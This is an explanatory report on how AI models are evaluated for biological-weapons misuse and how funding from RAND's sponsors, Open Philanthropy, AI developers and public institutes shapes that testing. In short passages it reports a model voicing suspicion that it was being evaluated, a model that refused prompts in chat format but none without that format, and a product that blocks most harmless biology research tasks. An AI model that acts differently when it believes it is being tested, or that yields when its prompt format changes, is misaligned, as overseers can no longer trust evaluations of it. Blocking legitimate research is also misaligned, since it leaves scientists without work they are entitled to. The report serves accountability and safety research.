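# Who funds research on AI and biological weapons, and how funding affects the tests

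## How AI models are tested for biological misuse, and who tests them

AI companies, governments and independent researchers test whether AI models could help someone make or use a biological weapon. Most tests cover large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, but some cover specialised models that design proteins or genetic sequences. This testing is part of biosecurity, which means measures against the deliberate misuse of biological agents and knowledge. AI companies fund some of the testing and also make the models being tested, which is one reason to ask whether funding affects the results.

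The problem is difficult in biology because much of the research is dual-use, meaning its results can be used for both good and harm. An explanation that helps a vaccine developer may also help an attacker. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

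### The question behind the tests

Developers and governments want to know about a difference. Libraries and search engines already hold a great deal of biology, so a model adds danger only to the extent that a person who has it can do something harmful that the same person could not do without it. Researchers call this difference uplift. Suppose that 50 people attempt a harmless laboratory task with a model and 50 attempt it without one, and that 10 succeed in the first group and 5 in the other. The success rates are 20% and 10%, and the uplift is 10 percentage points. (With groups this small, chance alone could easily produce such a gap.)

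How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. A clear account of a basic technique is very useful to a beginner but useless to a virologist, so a test built for beginners may reveal very little about how much a model would help experts. Testers therefore start from a threat model, a stated assumption about who would attack, with what skills and resources, and by what route. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, convenes a group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States to compare methods. The group's plan, *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, separates cases in which AI lowers barriers for people with little expertise from cases in which it extends what capable people can do.

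### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers score AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, uses the term for several kinds of test. Some resemble a written biology exam. Others give the model software tools and a task with many steps. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines hazardous requests and still answers harmless ones.

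Benchmarks are cheap to repeat and can be used to compare models with each other and with human experts. SecureBio, a non-profit that builds such tests, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in October and November 2026, before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version scored about 61% on a set of difficult virology questions, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The score covers only the questions the model agreed to answer, so it reflects more capability than a member of the public would get from the released product with its safeguards on.

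Scores also depend on test conditions. NTI gives the example of a "reasoning effort" setting, which can change a model's result but which testers do not always report. Refusal scores can vary even more. Stephen Turner's *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* describes a small weekend project, without peer review, in which one model refused 65 of 75 prompts in the usual chat format and none of them without that format. A score from launch day also may not describe the product a month later. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology prompts jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November.

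### Red-team exercises

In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker. They can follow up on a promising answer, rephrase a refused request or change their approach, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. OpenAI tried a version of this with GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a copy of the model without safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary who has no specialised knowledge and is looking for ideas. Overall, they judged the model weak at producing creative or novel threats.

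Critics usually complain that red-teaming lacks a comparison. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that exercises tend to stop once the model produces harmful text, without testing whether a user could act on it, and that reports rarely establish what the same person could have done with a search engine.

In an expert exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic collected estimates of how long the work would have taken without the model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The estimates of time saved are informative,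 but nobody tested them by running the exercise without the model.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study compares people working with an AI model to people working without it, preferably assigned to the two groups at random. The task may take place on paper, on a computer or in a "wet" laboratory, where participants handle real biological material. This kind of test comes closest of the three to answering the question that governments ask.

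The choice of comparison group determines what a study can find. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that Reflection, an AI developer, ran before releasing its Beam model. In this paper exercise, novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, a competing model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, whereas the control group in such trials usually has no AI model. This is a reasonable design for a company deciding whether its release would increase the existing risk. However, it cannot show how much either model adds to an internet search, and two models that both helped a great deal could show no difference. Reflection reports that the result was not statistically significant, that the trial covered one pathogen, and that the company treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several.

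Turner's *Five Things* summarises an argument by Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who ranks the evidence in four tiers: argument from first principles, tests of the model alone, uplift studies, and an actual incident. He argues that an uplift study large enough to be reliable costs millions and goes out of date when the next model appears. He proposes recording closely how participants use the model, matching their failures and successes to benchmark tasks, and rerunning those tasks cheaply on each new model. SecureBio makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but other researchers could check the proposal by seeing whether benchmark scores rise and fall with the results of human trials.

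### From capability to risk

NTI states that none of these evaluations directly measures biological risk. An attack requires a person who wants to carry it out, materials, equipment, practical skill, a series of steps that all succeed, and authorities who fail to detect it. A test covers one or two of these conditions. To conclude from a test result that a model raises the risk, an analyst must show that the model removes an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped the attacker, or that it makes the harm worse.

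A model's high score on an exam may mean little if the attacker has no laboratory. Evidence that a model can help someone rescue a failed experiment may mean more, if failed experiments are what would have stopped that person. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind SecureBio's refusal benchmark, describes a gap between benchmarked knowledge and real laboratory capability. Models' mistakes may explain part of that gap. SecureBio and RAND researchers who read the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial found that models frequently gave novices incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

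Low scores need equally careful interpretation, because the model may lack the ability, the test may be insensitive, or the testers may not have worked hard enough to draw the ability out. A model's awareness that it is being tested further complicates interpretation. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic believes makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

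A test of safeguards covers only the version tested. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) describes a channel for contractors in which Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not operate for 11 months. Tests of the public product would not have found this gap.

### Who runs the tests

AI developers have access to their models before anyone else and test them in-house. The Frontier Model Forum lists 18 public documents from 2023 and 2024 that describe or mention biological tests, and developers wrote nine of them. The Forum calls the list non-exhaustive. Six of the 18 documents involved a controlled study with human participants, and five of those six came from developers. Other groups have since published human trials.

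The main government institutes that test models are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Government laboratories, such as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, contribute scientific staff and facilities. Public bodies can also receive private money. For example, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab has government funding and commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

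Think tanks study policy and sometimes run experiments. RAND, a US research organisation, does both. Some of its staff have also worked in government. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes how she built up the federal government's capacity to evaluate AI models at NIST before she joined RAND.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the AI developer that tests the developer's model. Examples include SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that mostly studies how well models act on their own. Commercial firms, often under contract, build or run particular tests. For instance, Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could complete unaided. OpenAI published the exercise but said it had no threshold yet for a worrying result.

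These categories overlap, and the field is small. Turner noticed that SecureBio appeared in one week's news both as a source of the argument for benchmarks and as a partner with special access to an OpenAI biology model.

### What a result can change

Developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company commits to adding protections. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it kept its existing biological safeguards for the public version. In November it reached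 the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI uses levels called High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biological tests for each.

Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, and Anthropic passes those requests to an older model. Organisations that want the less restricted version must apply for it. Much of the burden falls on scientists with harmless projects. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks on an earlier version by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

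A threshold defined in words leaves a lot of room for judgement. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell below CB-2 but asked what score would have put it above. Anthropic can also change the threshold, and the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated one for novel biological and chemical weapons. A developer in this position writes the standard, runs many of the tests and decides whether its own product has passed.

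### Four routes for influence

It is easy to confuse who funds an organisation, who funds a given study, and who controls access to the model. An evaluator may take no money from a developer and still depend on it for access. None of these ties is evidence that anyone changed a result, but they create four ways a funder or developer could affect what the public learns.

Funding first affects the tests when funders choose which questions to study. The Frontier Model Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it had supported new benchmarks on virology and bacterial threats, working with a grant programme called the AI Safety Fund. Those may well be the right priorities, but a danger that no funder picks can go unmeasured even if every study is honest.

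Much of the result depends on how the trial is designed, including who counts as a novice, what the control group may use, how long participants get and how many take part. A small trial will often miss a moderate effect, and a careless reader may take "no significant difference" as reassurance. That would suit a company about to release a model, while an organisation that raises money to fight biological threats might have the opposite incentive.

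Before a model is released, outsiders can test only the versions that the developer supplies, and only for as long as it allows. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. OpenAI provided several versions, including one without biological safeguards, and suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities. SecureBio says that it kept control of its methods. With the external filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests on one hazardous task, a problem that SecureBio could not have seen with the filters on. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of the requests.

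The last route, control of publication, is the hardest to judge from outside because there are good reasons for secrecy. Some findings are information hazards, meaning true information that could enable harm if published. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing research questions, main findings and limitations, sharing full threat models only within trusted networks, and keeping a model's specific weaknesses private. It also reports that some experts think claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability call for more openness than usual, since outsiders need to check them. OpenAI's exercise with the two pandemic experts produced roughly that kind of claim, and the company published their verdict but withheld the specific findings on safety grounds.

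## Where the money comes from

Organisations that test AI models for biological misuse get their money mainly from defence and other government departments, philanthropic donors, AI developers, and public AI institutes. Many draw on several of these sources at once. RAND is the most useful example because it publishes audited accounts and a list of its larger funders, and includes funding statements in its reports.

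The terms of a payment matter as much as its size. Two research groups that each receive $1 million can have very different amounts of freedom, depending on what they promised in return.

### Contracts, project grants and discretionary gifts

Under a contract, a client buys a specified piece of work. RAND's research contracts set out the work RAND will do, the timeline, and when it will deliver the final report, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025. The client can therefore influence the question and the schedule before the research starts, and can decide afterwards whether to order more. Some contracts also let the client review drafts or hold back publication, but outsiders can't tell which ones without seeing the agreement.

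A project grant usually gives researchers more freedom, because the funder is supporting a project they have described, and often proposed, rather than buying a finished product. The funder can still attach conditions. Under RAND's accounting rules, a grant is conditional if RAND must meet a requirement before it has a right to the money, such as a performance target or a limit on how it spends the grant, and if the funder can otherwise withhold the money or ask for it back. In September 2025, RAND had yet to earn $20.4 million in conditional grants from foundations and other non-governmental funders, and another $63.1 million from governments. Most of this money was for specific research.

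A discretionary gift gives the donor the least formal control, because the recipient decides how to spend it. But the donor chose the recipient, probably knew its plans, and can decline to give again. An organisation's head who hopes for another gift has a reason to keep the donor happy, even if the donor never asks for anything, and this pressure would not appear in the paperwork.

RAND recorded $96.7 million in contributions in its 2025 financial year. Donors placed restrictions on about 74% of that money, such as what RAND could spend it on or when. At the end of the year, a single donor accounted for about 68% of the contributions that donors had promised but not yet paid. RAND's accounts do not name that donor.

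### RAND's defence money

RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent non-profit two years later. The federal government still provides most of its revenue. RAND's *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026, gives total revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year, after subtracting subcontracts and research that RAND initiated.

| Source of revenue | $ million | Share |
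|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies | 82.1 | 17.5% |
| Air Force | 55.7 | 11.9% |
| Army | 47.1 | 10.0% |
| Health and Human Services and related agencies | 72.6 | 15.5% |
| Homeland Security | 58.3 | 12.4% |
| Other federal agencies | 18.4 | 3.9% |
| Contributions | 59.2 | 12.6% |
| Foundations | 32.2 | 6.9% |
| Private sector | 2.9 | 0.6% |
| All other sources | 41.2 | 8.8% |

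The top three rows add up to $184.9 million, so about 39% of RAND's revenue comes from US defence. The true share is probably a little lower, because the top row includes some agencies outside the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). RAND's *About NSRD* lists the State Department and civilian intelligence agencies among the clients of its national security division. Federal agencies of all kinds provide about 71% of RAND's revenue.

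Other sources give different figures for the defence share. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, repeats RAND's numbers for 2022, which work out at about 42% of a smaller total. Defence revenue has therefore grown in dollars but shrunk slightly as a share. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a ranking of federal contractors, puts RAND's defence revenue at $171.0 million out of $262.9 million, or 65%. This share is higher mainly because the ranking's total includes only federal contracts, not gifts, foundation grants or money from state clients.

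RAND does much of its defence work through federally funded research and development centres, which are research organisations run by an outside body under long-term government sponsorship. It operates three for the defence department: Project AIR FORCE, the Arroyo Center for the Army, and the National Defense Research Institute, which serves the Secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the Navy and others. A fourth centre works for the Department of Homeland Security. The Arroyo Center and the National Defense Research Institute list threat assessment among their subjects, and the homeland security centre also studies threats to the US, so a sponsor could commission work on biological weapons from any of these three.

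The contracts that fund the centres set a maximum amount, and sponsors place separate orders as they need work done. GovConWire's *RAND Receives $417M DOD Policy Research Support Contract* reports a five-year Pentagon contract for the National Defense Research Institute worth up to $417 million. The Pentagon committed no money when it signed, according to GovConWire, and expected the work to finish by the end of 2025.

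Individual orders also have different terms. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists an Air Force order for RAND's 2025 core research plan that covers costs but pays no fee, and another defence order that pays costs plus a fixed fee. The government placed both without competition. RAND says the government continually assesses its centres and makes them compete, but this may apply more to the larger agreements than to the orders under them. This arrangement gives RAND steady income and some protection from rivals, but also makes it depend on a few sponsors who know its work well and will order more.

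RAND's list of clients with active projects totalling at least $100,000 in 2025 includes the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Homeland Security office for countering weapons of mass destruction. Both deal with biological threats. The list doesn't give the subject of any project, so it doesn't show whether either agency paid for research on AI and biology.

### Who paid for RAND's 2026 study of AI agents

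An organisation's total revenue is weak evidence of who paid for any one of its studies. In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents (language models that can use software and carry out multi-step tasks). They measured whether the agents could choose suitable biological software for a task and then operate two such programs.

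RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology started the project itself and paid for it with "income from operations and gifts and grants from philanthropic supporters". The report's funding statement lists no defence sponsor. The named donors are Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the High Tide, Sea Grape and Valhalla foundations, and Chris Anderson and Jacqueline Novogratz. The organisations and Tallinn are also in RAND's list of funders for 2025.

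The report therefore isn't Pentagon-funded research just because about 39% of RAND's revenue comes from defence. However, the statement doesn't completely rule out government money, because it doesn't break down "income from operations". A small part of that income could have come from the fees that some government contracts pay RAND on top of costs, though nothing in the report indicates that it did.

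In the same statement, RAND says that clients, donors and grantors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. A reader can't check that from the report alone. RAND also says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its research topics and questions. It says it uses gifts and its endowment for work that is too new or too urgent for ordinary clients. A funder can influence RAND's choice of topics without changing its findings, so both claims can be true.

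### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

Coefficient Giving is a US grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, publishes its own records of many of the same gifts.

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for a policy training programme and a research fund (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*). Another $10.5 million followed that October, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, divided among the training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). A gift in May 2025 went to the same four programmes (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives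 (2025)*).

According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, Open Philanthropy funded RAND partly because it had been impressed by Matheny's earlier work at IARPA (a research agency for US intelligence), in the White House, and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

| Date | Amount | Use | Record |
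|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training programme and research fund | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, research fund, graduate school, China centre | Open Philanthropy |
| By May 2024 | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme and research fund | Good Ventures |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
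| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same four programmes as October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, an AI testing project | Longterm Wiki, discussed below |

The gifts total $56 million. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to use $46 million of that, which was everything except the Canary money. The gifts are large compared with RAND's earlier fundraising. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners*, an article about that fundraising, put RAND's philanthropic contributions at $9.9 million when RAND was starting a campaign to raise $400 million. RAND's own figure for contributions in 2025 was about six times the $9.9 million.

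The amount of the biosecurity gift is uncertain. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both listed it as $14 million, but other copies of the foundation's records show $16.5 million. Open Philanthropy may have added $2.5 million later, or someone may have combined the gift with one of the separate $2.5 million gifts. The published entries don't directly support either explanation. The table uses the lower figure, and the higher one would bring the total to $58.5 million.

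Matheny had discretion over the biosecurity gift and chose to spend it on research into pandemic preparedness and on training people for careers in biosecurity. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, recommended the gift, and Open Philanthropy classed it as biosecurity funding, so donor and recipient probably had a similar idea of what the money was for. But Open Philanthropy did not specify a study, a method or a date for a report, whereas a contract would have.

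RAND's current list of funders includes the National Philanthropic Trust "as recommended by Coefficient Giving" under unrestricted gifts, but the name "Open Philanthropy" does not appear. The trust manages donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose owners recommend where the money goes. It also appears under directed gifts, with no adviser named. In such cases, the public can see which charity sent the money but not who chose the recipient.

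### Canary

Canary is a joint project of RAND and METR to develop and run tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced about $38 million for it. The Audacious Project, based at the non-profit TED, brings together large donors such as the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Valhalla Foundation. METR expected to receive about $17 million for its work on how well models act on their own. The remaining $21 million or so was presumably for RAND, whose part of the project deals mainly with misuse.

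Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), an entry in an online database of grants, lists the $10 million gift from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The database took the figure from the funder's published records, and an automated check matched the recipient, amount and date. The funder called this a gift too, but gave it for a particular project, so it resembles a project grant more than the earlier gifts do.

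Adding the $10 million to the $38 million could count the same money twice. Lee and colleagues thank Coefficient Giving in a list of donors that ends with "as part of The Audacious Project". If that phrase applies to every donor on the list, the $10 million may be Coefficient Giving's share of the money METR had already announced.

RAND's *Canary* credits the Audacious Project and says that RAND's discretionary research funds also support related work. Some of Open Philanthropy's earlier gifts paid for a research fund at RAND. The same donor may therefore have supported this area both by earmarking money for it and by giving money that RAND later chose to spend on it, but the published figures are not detailed enough to confirm this.

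### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

For several years, Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also owned part of Anthropic, whose models these organisations test. He was a major investor in the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025.

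A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not it does. When Open Philanthropy made its 2023 and 2024 gifts to RAND, Moskovitz stood to gain personally if Anthropic became more valuable. It's hard to say which research findings would have helped him. Evidence that AI models are dangerous could lead to rules that cost Anthropic money, but the same rules could help Anthropic if its competitors found them harder to meet.

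The transfer means that Moskovitz no longer profits personally from the shares, but a charity that owns Anthropic shares still has more to give away when the company does well. The Examiner does not report that Moskovitz tried to change any study's findings, and it notes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

CSET, which Matheny founded, received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding at the time. Any money it received in 2019 and 2020 came before Anthropic's first funding round. These links later became part of a political dispute over AI policy.

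CSET depended on Open Philanthropy far more than RAND does. Even if RAND had received all $56 million in one year, it would have been only about 12% of RAND's 2025 revenue. But donors may matter more than that figure suggests to the small part of RAND that tests AI models. Defence department money could not easily replace philanthropic money there unless the department wanted to commission the same research. It would be best to measure dependence for the team doing the work, but RAND's list of revenue sources does not include a budget for each team.

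Other think tanks have a similar mix of funders. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which studies defence and technology policy in Washington, received at least $500,000 each from Open Philanthropy, the weapons maker Northrop Grumman and an Air Force office in the year to September 2023. CNAS lists Google's charitable arm and CSET in the next band, between $250,000 and $499,999. CSET had itself relied on Open Philanthropy, so some of Open Philanthropy's money may also have reached CNAS through CSET. The bands show roughly how much each donor gave, but not what the money paid for.

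### Money from AI developers

AI developers provide very little of RAND's revenue. The entire private sector accounts for 0.6%, and the only large AI developer on RAND's 2025 client list is Microsoft, through its Dutch business. Developers are a more important source of income for the specialists who build and run biological tests.

AI companies fund some of this research through the Frontier Model Forum. With the AI Safety Fund, the Forum supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, and a bacterial benchmark of about 1,000 prompts from a firm called Nemesys Insights. The Forum did not publish the amounts. A company that pays through a shared fund has less control over a particular test than one that hires the tester directly, because it has to agree with the other contributors. The companies still have a common interest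 in which risks the fund covers and how testers measure them.

The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, are also paying for a large laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices. The funding announcement included an unusual condition that a board of experts in biosafety and national security would review the results before publication and determine whether and when the public saw them. There is a good case for this, since the results could help an attacker, but it also means that someone other than the researchers controls publication. The Forum called the board independent but did not say who would appoint it.

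Developers also hire firms to run particular tests, and the OpenAI Foundation has made a grant to SecureBio. Access to unreleased models isn't recorded as revenue, but an evaluator may value it more than a small grant because only the developer can provide it.

### SecureBio and the public AI institutes

SecureBio's publicly reported funders include every kind discussed here except a defence department. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 and lists three related grants: $4 million over three years for general support (any of SecureBio's work), $3.43 million for a programme that looks for signs of new pandemics through genetic sequencing, and $18,550 for a website that tracks how AI models score on biology tests.

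Less than 1% of this total of about $7.5 million, or $55,550, was specifically for AI testing. SecureBio could also spend the general support on AI testing, so the testing may have received more. A search of the records for grants labelled "AI" would miss that general support, which SecureBio had the most freedom to spend as it chose.

Public institutes buy more specific work. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological tests that would help the Commission apply the EU's AI Act. SecureBio called this its second major government contract for such tests, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It did not give the value of either contract.

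The European work lasts three years and is part of a wider contract covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the contract, and SecureBio is a member. SecureBio will supply existing tests, write new ones where the Commission's coverage has gaps, measure how human experts perform, and build software for running the tests. Because the Commission decides what it needs and SecureBio has agreed to deliver it, the Commission has more formal control over this work than Open Philanthropy has over how its general support is used.

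A public contract can reduce an evaluator's dependence on AI companies, but it doesn't guarantee different tests or testers. Nemesys Insights, which built the bacterial benchmark with support from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, belongs to the same contracted group as SecureBio. The European Commission, which will apply the AI Act to developers, is therefore relying on two organisations whose earlier tests the Forum helped pay for. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few organisations have the necessary expertise. The Commission can limit the problem by commissioning new tests and checking the old ones, and its contract covers both.

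A different organization has funded each stage of work on the Virology Capabilities Test. The Frontier Model Forum supported its development while SecureBio was still writing the questions. Open Philanthropy then paid $37,000 for a study of how experts score on the test when they work as a group, which gives AI models a different human standard to beat than virologists working alone. The European Commission is now paying SecureBio to fit the test into the Commission's own system for assessing models. By the time Open Philanthropy and the Commission became involved, the questions had been written, and the main decisions left were which humans to compare the models with and what to do about a high score.

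## How funders influence which threats are studied

Funders can influence research on AI and biological weapons before anyone writes a test question. Researchers can't study every possible attack, attacker and AI model, and funders usually have a say in which ones they choose. It is hard to count the studies that are never done as a result.

### How a research agenda takes shape

The most open way funders influence which threats are studied is a call for proposals, in which they announce a subject and invite researchers to respond. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues mention a US government request for "peaceful proxy" evaluations. These check an AI model's biological designs using stand-ins for dangerous laboratory work, which reduces the risk of an accident. A scientist who wanted to study how attackers obtain equipment instead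 would have to find another funder or change subject.

When a sponsor commissions a study, the sponsor and the researchers usually agree on a statement of task, which lists the questions the researchers must answer. One sentence in that statement can exclude much of a subject from the study.

Funders also influence which threats are studied through hiring and fellowships, though more slowly. Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND paid for training as well as research, and people who spend their first year in the field studying pandemics may well continue to do so. The funder also chooses among applicants, and a rejected applicant may leave the field without anyone outside noticing.

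Some funders also help to frame the discussion among experts. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, brought together more than 50 people from universities, companies and government to discuss AI and biology. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the event and helped to convene it, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). One of the institute's staff also wrote a paper on how to frame the risks, the first of three that participants received beforehand.

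The policy options from the meeting include funding a long-term research agenda with new benchmarks. A donor therefore paid for a discussion that led to a call for more spending in the donor's own field. But the participants disagreed. Some thought AI was opening biology to more people, while others warned that hands-on skill and patchy data made it hard to predict how much AI would help an attacker.

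Researchers also influence funders. In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), Pannu, Gebauer and three colleagues, who worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and RAND, urged governments to decide faster which risks deserve the most attention, and recommended drawing on past experience with pandemic-scale risks. If a government takes such advice and then pays for the work, the researchers who do the work have also set its agenda. RAND and NTI also gathered about 25 experts in Paris in 2025 for a meeting where one of the three sessions dealt with research agendas, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*.

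### The National Academies study

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private institutions that advise the US government. Their study of AI and biology is a good example because the public can compare what the president asked for, what the sponsor and the Academies agreed to, and what the committee did.

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains that the order required the Department of Homeland Security to report on which types of AI model posed the biggest chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Department of Defense had to commission a study from the National Academies. The preface to the Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) confirms that the department did so under the order.

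The text of the order, in the Federal Register (2023), sets the study four tasks:

- (A) to assess "the ways in which AI can increase biosecurity risks", including risks from generative models trained on biological data, and recommend how to reduce them;
- (B) to consider "the national security implications of the use of data and datasets" that the government owns, hosts or pays for, when developers train generative AI on them;
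- (C) to assess how "AI applied to biology can be used to reduce biosecurity risks";
- (D) to consider "additional concerns and opportunities" in AI and synthetic biology that the Secretary of Defense "deems appropriate".

None of the four mentions pandemics, and the first is broad enough to cover a chatbot that helps someone plan a small local attack. The National Academies' published statement of task repeats the first three almost word for word, omits the fourth, and adds that the study will concentrate on transmissible threats that could cause epidemics or pandemics. The committee interpreted its task as covering tools trained on biological data and treated general chatbots as outside its scope, except as a possible future way of operating those tools.

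The sponsor had some part in setting the study's scope. In the acknowledgements, the National Academies thank the Department of Defense for "support and guidance in forming the scope for the study". They do not say who proposed limiting it to pandemics. It could have been the department, the White House or the Academies' own staff. The limit may also have been a sensible division of labour, since Homeland Security was already looking at AI models more generally.

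The committee had some freedom to widen the task, and it used it. It decided that smaller, local threats were worth examining too, according to the National Academies, and this changed what the report could find. The committee assessed three harmful uses of AI tools, and the National Academies summarise the results:

| Harmful use | What tools could do at the time | Likely scale |
|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins and other simple molecules | Already possible | Local |
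| Making an existing pathogen more virulent | Tools might model a few specific features, but data were poor | Possible epidemic or pandemic |
| Designing a virus from scratch | Not possible with any available tool | Possible epidemic or pandemic |

The firmest finding about an existing danger therefore concerned toxins, which were among the local threats the committee had added. If the committee had considered only epidemics and pandemics, its report would probably have been more reassuring without containing any errors.

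The committee also found that AI helps most with ideas and design. Someone still has to make the biological agent, and AI tools do not necessarily remove that obstacle. The committee recommended that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) adopt an "if-then" strategy. They would watch for new kinds of biological data and, when such data became available, check whether AI models had gained the related ability.

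Some of this is out of date. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* describes the tools of 2024, and *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* cites later work in which language models trained on genomes helped scientists generate new bacteriophages. That work raised concern that similar approaches could be used on small viruses with pandemic potential.

The Academies have safeguards against pressure from sponsors. Committee members serve as individuals, and outside experts review the draft in confidence. But part of the reviewers' job is to check whether the report responds to its charge, so they are better placed to catch a conclusion that the evidence does not support than to object that the sponsor asked too narrow a question.

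The Department of Defense may have influenced the committee's methods as well as its scope. The committee used a framework from a 2018 Academies report on synthetic biology. Defense Daily's *National Academy Of Sciences Investigating Synthetic Biothreats For Pentagon* quotes an official who wanted a study, probably the one that produced that report, to "separate the science fiction from reality". The request was reasonable and could have led to findings that raised or lowered concern.

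### What four reports include and leave out

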